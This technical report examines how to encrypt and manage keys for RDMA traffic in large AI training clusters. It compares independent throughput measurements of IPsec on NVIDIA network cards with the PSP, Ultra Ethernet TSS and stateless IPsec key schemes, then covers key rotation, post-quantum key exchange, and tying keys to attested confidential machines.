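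Diamond, Graham and Clark, in *Securing InfiniBand Networks with the Bluefield-2 Data Processing Unit*, joined two workstations with a 100 Gb/s cable and put a BlueField-2 in each. They sent ordinary TCP traffic with and without encryption, and with and without hardware offload. In each case they tried ten packet sizes and one to eight parallel streams, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 960 tests. The highest average speeds were:

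| | Without offload | With offload |
|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted | Just over 15 Gb/s | Over 30 Gb/s |
| IPsec | About 6.5 Gb/s | Nearly 16 Gb/s |

The 16 Gb/s result does not show how fast the card can encrypt, because even unencrypted traffic used less than a third of the link. Something other than encryption was limiting throughput. Diamond and colleagues suspected that the software switch on the card was overloaded in the unencrypted test without offload. They also had not run NVIDIA's tuning tool, because undoing its changes would have meant reinstalling the software on every machine.

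*Securing InfiniBand Networks with End-Point Encryption* (Diamond, 2022), a master's thesis, tested RDMA on the same type of card. It used standard benchmarks that sent, read and wrote data over RoCE version 2, with maximum packet sizes from 256 to 4,096 bytes. With IPsec in hardware, throughput reached nearly 86 Gb/s. A 100 Gb/s link can carry at most about 97 Gb/s of data with full packets and IPsec's headers. Unencrypted traffic was only slightly faster than encrypted traffic, though the difference was statistically clear, so encryption explains only a small part of the shortfall.

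The thesis also contains a much worse result for ordinary Ethernet packets of up to 1,518 bytes, which the card forwarded at about 99 Gb/s without encryption but at less than 5 Gb/s with IPsec. Diamond attributes this to the IPsec configuration, which sent these packets, but not RoCE packets, through the operating system on the card's Arm cores before they reached the encryption circuits.

Packet rates support this explanation. At the largest packet sizes tested, 16 Gb/s of TCP traffic is about 225,000 packets per second, and 5 Gb/s of Ethernet traffic is about 410,000. Software spends roughly the same time on every packet, whatever its size, so a limit of a few hundred thousand packets per second suggests a software bottleneck. The RoCE result, which used the same encryption circuits without software handling each packet, is about 2.6 million packets per second.

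The RDMA traffic behind the 86 Gb/s figure may not have been encrypted. Diamond put a third card between the two workstations to confirm encryption before each test, but the written procedure checks a ping containing the words "Hello World". A ping passes through the operating system while an RDMA write does not, so a card could encrypt the ping and miss the RDMA write. The small but clear loss of speed under IPsec suggests that the card was encrypting the RDMA traffic, and the published chapter by Diamond and colleagues repeats the result. A capture of the RoCE packets would have been stronger evidence.

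### Evidence from other hardware

Another independent figure for NVIDIA hardware is 58 Gb/s on a 100 Gb/s port with packet offload. A user reported it in the forum thread *CX6-DX Crypto enable card IPsec full offload performance* for the ConnectX-6 Dx, the same network chip as in the BlueField-2. The speed did not change between 4 and 32 CPUs, so the CPUs were probably not the limit. The cause could be the bandwidth limitation that NVIDIA warns about, or a setting the user missed.

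*RoCE BALBOA* (2025) tested encryption on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Its design moves data through the card 64 bytes, or four AES blocks, at a time. Encrypted RDMA traffic filled a 100 Gb/s link, and encryption added 25 nanoseconds of delay. A 16-core server CPU encrypting the same kind of traffic reached about 29 Gb/s at best. The AES circuits took up 5% of the FPGA's main logic, small enough to duplicate for faster ports.

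That design used ECB mode, which lacks AES-GCM's nonce and authentication tag, so a secure version would need more circuits. But the speed is achievable, since Google's 1RMA card had already encrypted RDMA-style traffic at 100 Gb/s in 2020.

*RoCE BALBOA* also states that the encryption hardware on BlueField cards cannot fill their links. It cites its team's initial research, without giving figures, and the 2022 paper with the 16 Gb/s result. Unencrypted traffic in that paper also fell far short of the link's speed, so the result does not show that the encryption circuits set the limit. The 2022 paper also concerns the BlueField-2, not the cards that clusters now use.

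The May 2026 switch experiment by Bångsbo and colleagues peaked at 1.9 Gb/s, which shows how much dedicated circuits matter. Their Tofino switch had no AES circuits, so the program replaced the cipher's arithmetic with lookup tables calculated from the key, and it would not compile for 384-byte payloads. A card with a separate circuit for each round of AES can start a new block every clock cycle, while the switch had to send each packet through again for every round, using capacity that other packets needed. Intel is also phasing out the Tofino line, so a faster version would need different hardware.

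### Why encrypted traffic slows down

Small packets are the hardest to encrypt at line rate because the card has to find a security association, build a nonce and finish a tag for every packet, regardless of its size. At 800 Gb/s, full IPsec packets arrive every 42 nanoseconds, but packets with 256-byte payloads arrive every 3.7 nanoseconds, which is fewer than four clock cycles at 1 GHz. The card can work on many packets at once, but each pipeline stage must still accept a new packet within that time.

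Small packets can keep a network card below line rate even without encryption. *XenoFlow* (2025) used a BlueField-3 with 100 Gb/s ports to spread requests among servers. It came close to filling a link only with payloads larger than 1,024 bytes, even though the card had just two forwarding entries to check. Large gradient exchanges are less affected because most of their packets are full.

A large number of security associations can also slow a card. IPsec needs one for each direction, so a card that communicates with 8,000 others needs 16,000. At 100 bytes each, which is a rough guess, they would take up 1.6 MB. If they don't all fit in the card's fastest memory, the card has to fetch the missing ones from slower memory before it can process their packets. If a fetch takes one microsecond, a card running at 800 Gb/s could have sent 24 full packets in that time. The card can avoid some of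 that delay by working on other packets, but not if most packets need a fetch.

The effect depends on how the training job communicates. In a ring all-reduce, a card exchanges data with two neighbours and needs only four associations. Mixture-of-experts layers can require exchanges with many more nodes. The tests by Diamond and colleagues used a single pair of cards, so they did not measure the effect of thousands of keys. In *BF3 Offload Limitations and Capacity Tuning for Improved Performance*, BlueField-3 user dickens.yeh listed nearly 46,000 traffic flows that the card was handling in hardware. Those were forwarding rules, though, and a security association also needs a key and a counter that changes with every packet.

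The largest losses come when the card's processor cores handle the packets. In the thesis, six of the BlueField-2's Arm cores encrypted less than 10 Gb/s, using 128-bit AES without authentication. When Diamond replaced the cipher with one that did nothing, the same program reached just over 40 Gb/s. Just moving packets through the cores therefore cut throughput to less than half of the link's speed. NVIDIA has since used faster cores, but port speeds have also risen.

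### When IPsec is on but RDMA stays readable

Several users have reported that after they configured IPsec, RDMA became slow, stayed unencrypted, or both. These reports are anecdotes about setup and do not show how fast a correctly configured card would run.

The forum thread *IPSec RDMA using Bluefield-3* gives the clearest account. A user connected two servers through a switch that copied their traffic to a third machine. With IPsec running in software, the third machine received encrypted packets. After the user moved IPsec to the network card, ordinary traffic ran at 10 to 20% of the port's speed and RDMA at less than 10%, and the third machine received no encrypted packets.

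NVIDIA's support team replied that the missing ESP packets meant the offload had failed. But the team's sample commands left out the word "packet", which NVIDIA's documentation includes for RDMA. Without it, Linux normally requests crypto offload, which cannot encrypt RoCE, so a user who followed the advice exactly could have had the same problem.

That may be what happened in a second thread, *RDMA Encryption on BlueField-3*, where a user had followed the steps and still found RDMA slow and readable. The user captured packets on the card's Arm cores, where they might appear readable even if the card encrypted them later. But RDMA packets on the fast path should not pass through those cores, so their presence suggests that the new rules had moved traffic into software. That would explain how it could be both slow and unencrypted. When the user also asked whether the card could encrypt at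 line rate, NVIDIA pointed to documentation without answering the question.

In *IPSec RDMA using ConnectX-6 DX*, Sunil reported that a ConnectX-6 Dx encrypted ordinary traffic but left RoCE traffic readable. The machine ran Linux 6.1, while NVIDIA's documented minimum for packet offload is 6.6. A reply in the thread described a bug in NVIDIA's driver that affected received IPsec traffic and was fixed in Linux 6.15, so even an operator who meets the documented minimum may need a newer driver.

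This kind of failure is dangerous because a simple test can miss it. On Sunil's machine, a ping or a file transfer would have gone out encrypted, but a training job would have sent its gradients unencrypted.

### How an operator can check

The quickest check is to read the NVIDIA card's IPsec packet counters with the standard Linux tool ethtool. In the eight-GPU all-reduce from the earlier example, each GPU sends about 109,000 full packets, so the sending card's count should rise by about that many for each exchange. If the count barely rises, the RDMA traffic is bypassing IPsec.

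Counters depend on the card's firmware, so an operator should also look at packets on the cable. A capture on either server won't show whether they are encrypted, because the card encrypts data after it leaves the sending server and decrypts it before it reaches the receiving one. The operator can have a switch copy some traffic to another machine, or place a third card between the two nodes, as Diamond did. The capture should show ESP packets between the nodes and no readable RoCE packets, which use UDP port 4791. The capturing machine can drop most of the traffic, since a sample is enough.

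The test traffic must be RDMA. An operator can write a recognisable pattern into the other node's memory, check that it does not appear in the captured packets, and then decrypt them with a temporary test key to confirm it was there. The operator can also install a wrong key on one node. An RDMA transfer should then fail, and if it succeeds, IPsec is not protecting it.

An operator can check speed by running the same RDMA benchmark with and without encryption. On a 400 Gb/s port with 4,096-byte payloads, packet headers limit the data rate to about 392 Gb/s without encryption and 389 Gb/s with IPsec in transport mode. On an 800 Gb/s port, the limits are about 784 and 778 Gb/s. A much larger gap between the two results points to a limit in the card or a fault in its configuration. On a DPU, busy Arm cores during the test suggest that packets are going through software.

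A single stream between two idle nodes is too easy a test. The operator should send traffic in both directions at once, use every card in the node, and connect to as many other nodes as the training job will. The test should last long enough for the cards to heat up. Diamond kept a household fan running beside the workstations because the BlueField-2 overheated without strong airflow.

### What is missing at 400 and 800 Gb/s

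As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public independent measurements of RoCE encrypted with IPsec or PSP at 400 or 800 Gb/s. The table compares NVIDIA's port speeds with the available independent results.

| Card | Port speed | Independent result with encryption |
|---|---|---|
| BlueField-2 | 100 Gb/s | Nearly 86 Gb/s for RoCE, from Diamond |
| ConnectX-6 Dx | 100 Gb/s | 58 Gb/s, from one forum user |
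| ConnectX-7 | 400 Gb/s | None |
| BlueField-3 | 400 Gb/s | None, apart from two reports of failed setups |
| ConnectX-9 | 800 Gb/s | None |
| BlueField-4 | 800 Gb/s | None |

The newer cards may well encrypt full-size packets at close to these speeds. The encryption circuits are small, and designers can add more of them as ports get faster. NVIDIA also dropped its bandwidth warning after the ConnectX-6 Dx generation. Performance with small packets and thousands of keys is much harder to predict, because it depends on memory and lookup circuits whose limits NVIDIA has not published.

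The existing RDMA tests also moved data between the main memories of ordinary servers. None of them read from a GPU in confidential mode, and NVIDIA's published restriction on GPUDirect RDMA would have prevented them from doing so. Even a card that encrypts at 800 Gb/s can only send data as fast as the server delivers it.

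## How do thousands of network cards get their keys and change them?

If every pair of network cards had its own keys, a cluster of 10,000 cards would need about 100 million keys. Newer protocols avoid storing most of these by letting cards calculate them from a shared secret. Ultra Ethernet shares a secret most widely, using one for a whole training job, but a card that leaks it exposes the traffic of every card in the job. Keys also need frequent replacement because each can safely encrypt only a limited amount of traffic. A busy 400 Gb/s card needs a new key at least every half hour, and the change must not interrupt the training run.

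### How many keys a cluster needs

Because each direction of traffic needs its own security association, a cluster in which n cards all communicate with one another needs

n × (n − 1)

one-way associations, or 99,990,000 for 10,000 cards. Clusters of this size are no longer unusual. Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Training Network Fabrics*, describe training clusters growing to tens of thousands of accelerators. With 30,000 cards, the count would be about 900 million.

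In the smaller cluster, each card has to hold 19,998 associations, or about 2 MB at the earlier rough figure of 100 bytes each.

Most jobs use only a small part of this mesh. A ring all-reduce needs four associations per card, or 20,000 in total. Mixture-of-experts traffic needs many more. If a model's experts are spread over 256 GPUs in 32 nodes, each card may exchange data with 248 cards in other nodes, which takes 496 associations per card.

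The network layout can also reduce the number of associations each card needs. Many clusters connect the first card of every node to one group of switches, the second card to another group, and so on. Before data leaves a node, NCCL can move it over NVLink to the GPU whose card is on the same group of switches as the destination card. In a cluster of 1,250 eight-card nodes, each card then communicates with only 1,249 others and needs at most about 2,500 associations.

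### Negotiating keys for each pair

IPsec normally gets its keys from IKEv2, a protocol that two endpoints run directly with each other. They first exchange random numbers and Diffie-Hellman values, from which both calculate the same secret. They then use that secret to encrypt a second exchange, in which each side sends its identity and signs the earlier messages to prove that nobody altered them. After these two round trips, both ends have keys for one association in each direction. The IKEv2 software runs on the server's CPU or a DPU's Arm cores and installs the keys in the network card.

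Connecting every pair of 10,000 cards takes about 50 million handshakes, and each card takes part in 9,999 of them. If a handshake uses one millisecond of CPU time at each end, which is a rough guess, one core would need about ten seconds to do a card's share. That is a small delay in a run that lasts for weeks. Storing the state for every connection in the card's memory is a bigger problem, and the Ultra Ethernet Consortium gives this state as the reason why IPsec and TLS are difficult to deploy among large numbers of changing endpoints.

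With IKEv2, an attacker who compromises one card can read only the traffic that card sends or receives. Each handshake uses new Diffie-Hellman values, so an attacker who steals the card's signing key can't decrypt recordings of earlier sessions. The attacker can impersonate the card until the operator revokes its certificate.

MACsec has its own key agreement protocol, MKA, which works on one cable at a time. The devices at the two ends start with a shared secret. According to a technical note for IEEE 802.1, the standards group responsible for MACsec, an administrator can install this secret in advance, or the devices can obtain it through an earlier authentication exchange. One device then generates a random traffic key, encrypts it with a key derived from the secret, and sends it to the other. MKA devices exchange messages every two seconds, so a link is usually ready within a few seconds,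 and all the links can start at the same time.

A card needs MACsec keys only for its own cable, however large the cluster is. The operator has to manage keys for every cable, and a full-bandwidth network with three layers of switches has about 30,000 of them for 10,000 cards. Using the same secret for every cable would be easier, but an attacker who extracted it from one device could decrypt recorded key messages from all the other cables, and then their traffic. If each cable has its own secret, a compromised card exposes only one link, though the switches still handle readable data.

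### How PSP avoids storing receiving keys

A card that uses PSP can calculate the key for an incoming packet from a secret device key and an index in the packet header. pkg.go.dev's *psp* (2026), the documentation for an open-source implementation, describes a 32-byte master key and a derivation function that uses AES. The setup takes four steps:

1. Software on the receiving node asks its card for a key. The card chooses an unused 32-bit index, derives a key from it, and returns both.
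2. The software sends the key and index to the sending node over a connection that is already secure, such as TLS.
3. The sending card stores the key, encrypts packets with it, and puts the index in each header.
4. The receiving card reads the index, calculates the same key again, and decrypts the packet.

The receiving card therefore stores only its device keys, however many cards send to it. It keeps two so that senders can move from an old key to a new one, and the top bit of the index shows which key to use.

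With PSP, the sender still has to obtain and store a key for each connection, as the Ultra Ethernet Consortium points out. With one key per destination, a card that sends to 9,999 others would need about 440 KB for keys, indexes and counters. That's less than a quarter of the IPsec figure, but using separate keys for several connections to the same card would raise the total. The nodes also need secure connections for sending each other the keys, and setting up one for every pair would take about as many handshakes as IKEv2.

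An attacker who steals a card's device key can decrypt everything other cards have sent to it under that key, including traffic recorded earlier. The attacker could also use the card's stored sending keys to read and forge its outgoing traffic. Traffic between other cards stays safe.

### One key for a whole job

Ultra Ethernet's transport security layer (TSS) removes the per-connection state at both ends. All the cards in a secure domain hold the same 256-bit domain key, and a central manager controls membership. When a card joins, the manager sends it the key, an identifier unique within the domain, and the current settings. A job on 10,000 cards therefore needs 10,000 key deliveries instead of 50 million handshakes. If each delivery takes one millisecond, a single CPU core could complete them all in ten seconds.

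Each card stores two versions of the domain key, for the same reason that a PSP card keeps two device keys. Together with counters and settings, they take up roughly 100 bytes per domain. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC*, an article promoting Rambus products, describes a circuit design that includes both the database holding this data and the encryption circuits.

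The domain can use its key in different ways. In direct mode, every card encrypts packets with the domain key itself. In cluster mode, each sending card has its own key, which any member can calculate:

source key = KDF(domain key, source identifier, epoch, rekey value)

KDF stands for key derivation function, a calculation that nobody can reverse to recover the domain key. The epoch is a number that the manager controls, and the rekey value comes from the packet counter. The receiver finds all three inputs in the packet, so it doesn't need to store an entry for the sender.

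Cards from different manufacturers must calculate exactly the same key, or they cannot decrypt each other's packets. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.2 release notes* (2026) list a correction to the published pseudocode for this calculation, which had not matched the reference implementation.

#### What a member of the group can do

A card's separate source key does not protect it from other members of the domain, because a compromised card has the domain key and can calculate every member's source key. An attacker who can also capture traffic elsewhere in the network, for example through a cooperating switch, can use the compromised card's key to decrypt it. The attacker can also forge packets from other members, because a valid tag proves only that the sender holds the domain key. The receiver would have to rely on switches to block false source addresses.

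Within a single job using ZeRO-3, the group key gives a compromised node little extra power, because the node already receives all the weights its group shares and can corrupt an all-reduce by sending a false gradient of its own. The key adds more in a job with pipeline parallelism, because a node that normally sees only its own stage of the model could use the key and a network tap to read every stage.

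Operators could give each job its own domain and, in large jobs, also use a separate domain for each pipeline stage or group of experts. A card that belonged to ten domains would store only 20 keys, and the 24-bit domain number allows about 16.8 million domains.

TSS has a third mode, for clients and servers, in which clients cannot decrypt each other's traffic. The server holds the domain key, and each client receives only the key derived for its own identifier, which it uses to communicate with the server. This suits a storage system that serves many training nodes. It is less useful between GPUs, where every card both sends and receives. If each card acted as the server of its own domain, every other card would have to store a key for it, which brings back the state that PSP senders must keep.

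### A proposal for stateless IPsec

IPsec may get a similar method of calculating keys. *Stateless Encryption Profile for Enhanced Encapsulating Security Payload (EESP)* (Xia, Jiang and Yue, 2026) proposes it as an extension to EESP, a planned successor to the ESP packet format. The July 2026 document, by three employees of Huawei and China Mobile, is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains IPsec. The IETF has not adopted it as a standard.

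Under the proposal, an administrator gives each card one or more root keys. The card combines these into a master secret and calculates a data key as

data key = KDF(master secret, profile label, context, output length)

The context must include the key's group, the device or connection, the current epoch, and the direction if both directions use the same root key. Both ends must encode these fields identically, and a receiver that cannot reconstruct them must reject the packet instead of trying different values. A card may keep recently calculated keys in memory for speed, as long as the results stay the same.

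The draft covers arrangements that resemble both PSP and TSS. In a high-performance computing job, all the nodes can share a root key. In a pool of network cards, any card can take over another's traffic without copying thousands of keys. For AI clusters divided into several trusted groups, a DPU or switch at the boundary would decrypt traffic with one group's key and re-encrypt it with the other's. This keeps the groups' keys separate, but the device at the boundary can read all traffic between the groups.

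The draft leaves much undecided, including the exact KDF and the packet layout. It also lacks complete replay protection for receivers that store no state. It uses IKEv2 to agree on settings, so if every pair of cards had to run that negotiation, the cluster would again need the 50 million handshakes, though not the stored keys. Xia and colleagues warn operators to consider how much traffic a stolen root key would expose.

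The table compares the five methods for 10,000 cards that all communicate. The times and sizes use the rough assumptions given above.

| Method | State in each card | Setup | Exposed by one compromised card |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPsec with IKEv2 | 19,998 associations, about 2 MB | 50 million handshakes; ten seconds of CPU time per card | Its own traffic |
| MACsec with MKA | Keys for one cable | A few seconds, all cables in parallel | Traffic on its cable |
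| PSP | Two device keys and 9,999 sending keys, about 440 KB | 100 million keys to hand over | Its own traffic, including some recordings |
| UET TSS, cluster mode | Two domain keys, about 100 bytes | 10,000 deliveries; ten seconds for one core | All traffic in the domain |
| Stateless IPsec draft | A few root keys | Delivery of root keys, plus negotiation | All traffic whose keys come from the same root |

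For a RoCE cluster, PSP offers the best balance if the cards support it. IPsec with IKEv2 is also workable when each card communicates with a few hundred others. TSS makes very large groups easier to manage, provided the customer trusts every card in a job equally.

### How long a key can last

The packet counter sets one limit on a key's life. At 400 Gb/s, a card sends about 11.9 million full IPsec packets per second, so a 32-bit counter runs out after

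2³² / 11.9 million ≈ 360 seconds

or six minutes. An 800 Gb/s port uses it up in three. With 256-byte payloads, a 400 Gb/s port needs only about 32 seconds.

A 64-bit counter would last almost 50,000 years at the same rate. Both IPsec and MACsec have this option, called extended sequence numbers in IPsec and extended packet numbering in MACsec. Both send only the lower 32 bits of the counter, and the receiver works out the rest. sRDMA does the same but sends only the lower 24 bits. If an administrator leaves these options off in IPsec or MACsec, the cards will need a new key every few minutes.

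PSP's header has a 64-bit field for the part of the nonce that changes with each packet. The card should fill it with a counter, not random numbers, because a busy card would send about four billion packets in six minutes, and by then there is roughly a 40% chance that at least one random value has repeated.

#### The data limit of AES-GCM

AES-GCM also limits how much data a card should encrypt with one key, even if no nonce ever repeats. Under one key, the AES outputs that hide the blocks never repeat, whereas truly random values occasionally would. An attacker with enough encrypted data could use the missing repeats to learn a little about the contents. For σ blocks, the attacker's advantage over guessing is at most about

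σ² / 2¹²⁹

A card sending continuously at 400 Gb/s encrypts about a trillion full packets a day, or 4.2 petabytes of data in roughly 2.7 × 10¹⁴ blocks. If it used one key all day, the attacker's advantage would be about one in ten billion, which is still small, but designers of security protocols usually aim much lower. Hoefler and colleagues put the limit for TSS between 2²⁷ and 2³⁴·⁵ packets per key, depending on whether the analysis considers an attack on one user or on many at once. With full packets, the formula gives an advantage of about one in 17 trillion at the higher limit and less than one in 10¹⁷ at the lower one.

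| Packets sent | Significance | Time at 400 Gb/s | Time at 800 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2²⁷ | Lower TSS limit per key | 11 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 2³² | End of a 32-bit counter | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 2³⁴·⁵ | Higher TSS limit per key | 34 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 2⁴⁸ | End of the 48-bit TSS counter | 277 days | 138 days |

A card that sends continuously at 400 Gb/s would therefore need between 42 and 7,600 keys a day. A job that uses the link a fifth of the time would need a fifth as many. The number of cards it sends to has little effect on this total, because a card with a separate key for each destination has more keys to replace, but each key encrypts less data and so lasts longer.

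Sharing a key among senders makes the problem much worse, because the formula counts every block encrypted under the key, whichever card sends it. If 10,000 busy cards shared one key for a day, the attacker's advantage could reach about 1%. They would together pass even the higher TSS limit in 0.2 seconds. Each TSS card counts only its own packets, so an operator using direct mode would have to lower each card's threshold to allow for the others. No manager could realistically replace the keys in 10,000 cards five times a second, so direct mode is unsuitable for large, busy jobs.

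Cluster mode solves this because each source has its own key and can change it automatically. The card uses some of the upper bits of its packet counter as the rekey value in the key derivation. In the specification's example, it uses the top 16 bits of the 48-bit counter, so the key changes every 2³² packets, or about every six minutes at 400 Gb/s. Using five more bits would shorten the interval to 2²⁷ packets and satisfy the lower limit. The cards need no extra messages, because the receiver reads the counter from each packet.

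Automatic changes do not help after a theft, however. Anyone with the domain key can calculate all the later source keys as well.

### Changing keys without stopping a run

A training job can continue through a key change if receivers accept both the old and new keys for a short time. Each packet carries a number that identifies its key. In IPsec, the two ends negotiate a new pair of security associations while the old pair still works. The receiver installs its new key, the sender switches to it, and both ends delete the old key after the last packets encrypted with it have arrived. The overlap takes up extra memory in the card.

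PSP allows the same overlap at two levels. A sender that has used a key too often requests a new index and key from the receiver. The receiving card also replaces a device key from time to time. Keys derived from the previous device key work until the next replacement, and a sender that has not obtained a new key by then can no longer reach the card.

TSS changes the domain key through the central manager. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium gives this procedure:

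1. The manager tells every card to move to a new key, which it either sends or tells the card how to obtain.
2. Each card puts the new key in its spare slot and sets its receiver to accept both keys.
3. The card starts sending with the new key and resets its packet counter to zero.
4. After a transition period, the card stops accepting the old key.

Cards will not all make these changes at the same instant. If one card starts sending with the new key before another has installed it, the second card drops the packets and the first must send them again. This slows the job, and if the mismatch lasts too long, the connection closes. To avoid this, the manager can install the new key on every card first, wait for each card to confirm, and only then tell the cards to send with it.

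The manager also has to replace each key before it reaches its limit. A TSS card should warn the manager when a key is near its limit, and must drop outgoing packets once the key reaches it. Dropping packets keeps the encryption safe, but it means a failed manager could stop a training run even if every GPU and cable is working. The operator should therefore run more than one copy of the manager and set the warning early. In a job that changes its domain key once a day, a warning several hours before the limit would leave time for repairs.

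To remove a card, the manager must give the remaining cards an unrelated new key or move them to a new domain. Advancing the epoch isn't enough, because the removed card still has the domain key and can calculate source keys for every later epoch. The remaining cards also must not derive the new key from the old one alone, since the removed card could do the same.

Adding a card can expose older traffic for a similar reason. A new card that receives the current domain key could decrypt any traffic recorded since the manager introduced that key. An operator can prevent this by changing the key before the card joins.

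### When a node restarts or is replaced

A card that loses power may lose its packet counter. If it restarts with the same key and counts from zero, it will reuse its earlier nonces. An eavesdropper who recorded both sets of packets could compare two gradients or forge tags.

IKEv2 avoids this because a restarted node negotiates new keys. Under PSP, a restarted card can generate a new device key, and the other cards then need new sending keys for it. The danger comes from software that saves old sending keys to speed up recovery and reloads them without the latest counter. Restoring a virtual machine from a snapshot can cause the same problem if the snapshot contains both the keys and the counter.

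A group key needs more care because the rest of the job continues to use it during the restart. TSS builds its 96-bit nonce from three parts:

nonce = source identifier (32 bits) ‖ epoch (16 bits) ‖ packet counter (48 bits)

If a card cannot reliably recover its old counter after a restart, it must contact the manager before it sends anything. The manager then raises the epoch or changes the domain key. With a higher epoch, the counter can safely start from zero because the nonces are still new. Receivers can also reject packets with an old epoch, which blocks replays of packets recorded before the restart.

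The 16-bit epoch is large enough for this. If each of 1,250 nodes failed once every two years on average, one would fail about every 14 hours. Even if the manager raised the epoch for the whole domain each time, the 65,536 values would last about a century. They also become available again whenever the key changes.

Replacing a node raises the same issue if the new machine takes over the old one's address. TSS can use an IPv4 address as the source identifier, so the new machine would produce the same nonces as the old one unless the manager treated the replacement as a restart. The manager also has to store the latest epoch safely. If it restarted from an old backup and issued an epoch it had already used, it would cause the nonce reuse that epochs are meant to prevent.

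128-bit IPv6 addresses don't fit in the identifier field. If the packets carry no separate source identifier, TSS puts the domain number in the nonce instead, and two cards with the same epoch and counter will then use the same nonce. This is safe only if their keys differ, so the specification rules out direct mode in that configuration.

TSS also combines the nonce with a secret mask before encryption. Hoefler and colleagues explain that this counters attacks relying on fixed nonces. Without a mask, thousands of cards would start at the same counter value under different keys, and an attacker could test a guessed key against all of them at once.

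### Protecting recorded traffic from quantum computers

An attacker could record encrypted training traffic now and decrypt it years later with a quantum computer. The key exchange is the weak point, because a large enough quantum computer could solve the mathematical problem behind Diffie-Hellman and recover the secret from a recorded handshake. The best known quantum attack on AES is far less effective and could not feasibly recover a 256-bit key.

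Every ZeRO-3 step sends all the weights over the network, so the attacker might be able to recover the finished model from the traffic of one step at the end of the run and the messages that delivered the keys. Those messages often travel over a separate management network, so the attacker would have to record both networks.

Post-quantum key exchange uses mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. The US standard for it is ML-KEM. In its middle-strength version, one side sends a public key of 1,184 bytes, and the other returns 1,088 bytes containing a secret that only the first side can recover. An elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman exchange typically needs only 32 bytes each way. Engineers often run both exchanges and combine the results, so an attacker has to break both to learn the key.

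IKEv2 can add an ML-KEM exchange after the Diffie-Hellman one, which adds a round trip. A card that communicates with 9,999 others would exchange about 23 MB more data, which takes less than a millisecond at 400 Gb/s. PSP and TSS do not specify how keys reach the cards, so their protection depends on the connection that delivers the keys. A TLS connection that combines Diffie-Hellman with ML-KEM would be suitable. A TSS job needs only one such connection per card, and the training packets do not change.

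MKA uses AES to deliver its traffic keys, so a quantum computer would not help an attacker much if administrators installed strong 256-bit secrets over a safe channel. If the devices instead obtained their secrets through an authentication exchange, that exchange needs post-quantum protection.

Operators should upgrade key exchange before signatures. An attacker who records encrypted traffic today could decrypt it in ten years by breaking the key exchange, but learning to forge signatures by then would not help decrypt sessions that have already ended.

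There is now another reason to hurry. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithms, so it is unclear whether the protocols used between training nodes are affected, but it says that the newer US post-quantum standards are not.

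## How can a network key be tied to an attested machine?

A valid network key proves only that its user has the key. To tie the key to a confidential machine, a service called a key broker can check signed evidence from the machine's CPU, GPUs and network cards, then encrypt the key so that only the virtual machine it has checked can decrypt it. Current products support most of this process, but the last step is hard. The virtual machine must pass the key to its network card without the host reading it, and must confirm that the card is in the same server. The process also depends on the CPU's attestation keys staying secret, and researchers extracted such keys in 2025 with equipment costing less than $1,000.

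### What encryption leaves unproven

When two nodes set up IPsec with IKEv2, each proves that it holds the private key for its certificate. The certificate names the node but doesn't show where the private key is stored. An operator could run one node's software in an ordinary virtual machine, copy the private key out of its memory and impersonate the node. The operator could also copy the traffic keys without visibly changing the packets.

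Running the software in a confidential virtual machine is not enough either, because the hypervisor creates that machine and chooses what it starts with. The hypervisor could load a program that trains normally but also sends a copy of the weights elsewhere. *PAL*M* (2026), a method for attesting properties of AI models, therefore trusts a new virtual machine only after attestation.

The CPU's attestation report includes a measurement of the software that the virtual machine started with. The customer has to know the correct value in advance. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) lists an open-source tool, sev-snp-measure, that calculates it from the software image.

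### Admitting one node, step by step

The following protocol combines established attestation methods with a protected connection to the network card. It does not describe any single product.

1. The hypervisor loads the virtual machine's image and the CPU measures it. The hypervisor can read the image, so it must contain no secrets. If the hypervisor changes the image, the measurement changes too.
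2. The virtual machine generates a key pair in its private memory. It should get random numbers from a CPU instruction, because a hypervisor that supplied them could work out the private key.
3. The virtual machine contacts the broker, which sends back a random challenge. The host carries these messages and can block them, but it cannot answer with old evidence, which would lack the new challenge.
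4. The virtual machine collects signed measurements from each GPU and network card, using a number derived from the challenge. The host could redirect a request to a genuine device in another server.
5. The virtual machine hashes its public key, the challenge and the device evidence, and the CPU includes the hash in its signed report. If the host swaps in its own public key, the hash no longer matches.
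6. The broker checks all the signatures and compares the measurements with its policy. A compromised broker could admit an impostor or leak the traffic key.
7. The broker encrypts the traffic key with the virtual machine's public key and signs the message. The host cannot read the key. Without the signature, however, it could encrypt a key of its own and trick the virtual machine into using it.
8. The virtual machine decrypts the traffic key and installs it in the network card. The host could read the key at this point if the path to the card is unprotected.

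The value in step 5 is

report data = SHA-512(public key ‖ challenge ‖ device evidence)

Intel's and AMD's reports both have a 64-byte field for data the virtual machine chooses, exactly enough space for a SHA-512 hash. To check the signature in step 7, the virtual machine needs the broker's public key. The customer can put that key in the image, where the measurement protects it from changes.

The broker's policy should set minimum firmware versions and require debugging to be off, because a debugging mode can let the hypervisor read protected memory. It should also specify how many GPUs and cards a node has, and reject a device that another node has already presented.

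CPU and GPU evidence normally comes from separate services, but Intel and NVIDIA offer a combined check for TDX processors and H100 GPUs. The security company CENSUS tested both kinds of attestation on Google Cloud and reported that the core steps worked as expected. Neither kind of attestation covers the network card. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain passes.

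Releasing a key only after attestation is already common for other kinds of data. For example, Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a virtual machine that receives the key to an encrypted language model only after it passes attestation.

In Ultra Ethernet, the broker can release the domain key for the whole job. For IPsec or PSP, it could instead sign a short-lived certificate for the virtual machine's public key. The nodes would then use their certificates to agree on traffic keys with one another, and the broker would never have access to those keys.

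### Getting the key into the card

On an ordinary server, a Linux command passes an IPsec key to the network card's driver. The driver writes the key into a command in memory, which the card fetches over PCIe. A confidential virtual machine without a protected path to the card would have to put that command in shared memory. The hypervisor could then copy the key, which would defeat every earlier step.

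If the CPU has admitted the card through TDISP, the driver can leave the command in private memory, and the key reaches the card over the encrypted PCIe connection. The driver would need few other changes.

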